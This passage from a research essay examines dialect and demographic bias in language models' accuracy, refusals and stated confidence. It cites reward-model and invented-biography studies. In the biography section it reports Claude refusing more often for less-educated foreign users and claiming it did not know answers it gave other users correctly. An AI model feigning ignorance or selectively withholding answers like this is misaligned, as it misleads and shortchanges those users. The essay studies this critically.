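The reward models also scored the original answers in mainstream English 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations higher than their translations into African American Language. They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language, so training with them would push a model to reply to these users in mainstream English.

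On text written by people, six of the 17 reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no reliable preference. The translation program may explain why these results differ from those for translated text. It respells words to imitate pronunciation, and the reward models might be penalising the odd spelling. In an earlier test, readers rated the naturalness of such respellings at only 3 out of 5. However, the human-written texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they were unlike what reward models normally score. There is good evidence of bias against the program's version of the dialect, but not against the dialect as people write it.

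Mire and colleagues' results matter for hedging, though they didn't measure it, because reward models determine which answers training reinforces. A reward model that is worse at telling good answers from bad ones in a dialect will also be worse at judging when a hedge in that dialect is warranted. If the dialect's speakers have their own ways of signalling doubt, a reward model's preference for mainstream replies would make the language model less likely to use them.

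Dialect can also affect whether the answer is right. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models were less accurate on average when questions were in varieties other than standard American English. On one test, accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly in standard American English fell by 7 to 20 points when the questions were in Singaporean or African American English. That figure exaggerates the effect of dialect, because when a model starts with every answer right, rewording the questions can only lower its score. Speakers of these varieties would get more overconfident answers if the models' confidence didn't fall along with their accuracy, but the experiment didn't measure confidence.

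### Invented biographies

Other researchers leave the question alone and change what the model believes about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography before each multiple-choice question. One introduced Alexei, who comes from a small village in Russia, had little schooling and speaks imperfect English. In one experiment, the biographies for each country differed only in education. These are the shares of science questions that three models answered correctly:

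| | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian but by only 4 for the less educated American, so the combination of the two traits accounted for most of the drop. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama was much less accurate with any biography than with none, even the educated American's, which suggests that the extra text itself interfered with its answers. *Who's Asking?* (2025) similarly found that irrelevant personal details tended to lower accuracy, while details related to the question could raise it.

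Refusals count as failures in these figures. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a user biography. Some of these refusals sounded like honest doubt. In one, Claude cited the user's background and added, "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you." The user would reasonably conclude that Claude didn't know the answer, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that it gave other users the correct one.

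In other replies, Claude seemed to take on the character in the biography. When asked about investing, it answered in broken English that people in "my village" didn't worry about such things and that it knew little about them. This ignorance belonged to a fictional villager, so the reply is weak evidence of how the model expresses its own doubt.

The researchers acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures and that users seldom introduce themselves this way. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The results show that a stated identity can change accuracy and refusals, but not that real Iranians or Russians received worse answers. Simulated conversations are a poor substitute for real ones, and the full title of *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users "unreliable proxies for human users". That study recruited real participants and asked Americans among them which dialect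 they spoke. But its calibration error measures how well simulated users predict results with real ones, not whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Confidence by gender, race and age

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured stated confidence by the demographic group of a character the model played. The model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer, then answered them separately. Playing an expert raised its estimates and playing a layman lowered them, while accuracy stayed about the same. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were more underconfident when playing women than when playing men, and GPT-4o showed little difference.

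The results on race are harder to use because the paper contradicts itself. Its introduction describes the Asian character as more confident than the others, but its conclusion lists that character among those that made most models underconfident. In any case, a model that expresses less confidence when playing a woman won't necessarily do so when answering a woman.

Some studies concern the identity of groups mentioned in the text, not that of the user. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) compared the calibration of models' probabilities for male and female pronouns. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) tested seven models with questions about human rights and found that four hedged more about some identity groups than others.

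The closest thing to a calibration test on a dialect is in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), which tested a decision model called Jev on a labelling task in Indian English. The researchers expected Jev's calibration to be worse than usual, but its calibration error was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks. The other 21 models had errors of at least 0.181 on the dialect task. However, this was one task with 266 items, and Jev was labelling text, not answering the people who wrote it.

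Nobody appears to have measured whether an assistant's stated confidence is equally well calibrated for real users of different dialects, genders, ages or nationalities who write in the same language. Researchers could test this fairly simply by having people from two groups ask the assistant the same factual questions in their own words, then comparing the accuracy of the answers it gave with 80% confidence. If the true accuracy of those answers were 90% for one group and 70% for the other, about 60 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it were 82% and 78%, the same chance would require about 1,600 per group.

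The researchers would also need to vary the wording within each group, because *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence can change with the phrasing of the request, though less so in larger models. Rewriting prompts automatically would be cheaper. *It's How You Ask* (2026) had a model rewrite prompts in styles associated with women or men, for instance by adding "maybe" and "sort of". That could isolate the effect of a user's hedges, but it would only show how models respond to a stereotype of women's speech.

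### Should hedges depend on the user?

Ulmer and colleagues want models to adapt their expressions of uncertainty to each user, because people differ in what they know and how much risk they tolerate. They also want models to use similar expressions for similarly likely events. These aims are compatible if the model adapts only its wording, since readers attach different probabilities to the same word.

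Risk tolerance is a weaker reason to adapt. If the model gives its actual confidence, say 80%, a cautious user who acts only on answers that are at least 95% certain can apply that threshold herself. Understating the confidence as 60% to protect her would mislead her about every other decision that depends on the same fact.

The model's confidence should differ between groups when its accuracy does, as in the example with 90% and 70%. But group membership is often a crude guide to accuracy. A Marathi speaker who asks for the capital of France doesn't need an extra hedge just because the model is unreliable about Maharashtra. When the subject of the question explains the errors, the model can adjust its confidence by subject instead of by group.

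Sicilia and colleagues tested a method that corrects a model's confidence based on whether the user suggested an answer and how sure the user claimed to be. In one test, with users whose confidence was well calibrated, the corrected confidence explained 5% of the variation in whether the model's answers were right, while confidence from the ordinary method explained none. With poorly calibrated users, the correction made almost no difference.

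Guessing who the user is would be much riskier. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), several of six leading models treated a writer's style as a sign of age, and the least accurate of these stated 73% to 88% confidence in their guesses. A model that expressed doubt more simply to apparent teenagers would do the same to adults who write informally. Using a person's history can also cause harm. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), simulated learners taught by personalised models were 10.5% less accurate on average than those taught by standard ones, although the learners were small language models and humans might be harder to mislead.

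Some users may also dislike being imitated. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard American English.

The case for adapting to individuals is therefore much stronger than for adapting to groups. The individual accountants' interpretations of "probable" and "likely" differed far more than their countries' averages did, so a model that chose its words by nationality would misjudge many users. It could instead ask a user what chance they take "probably" to mean, or give a percentage.
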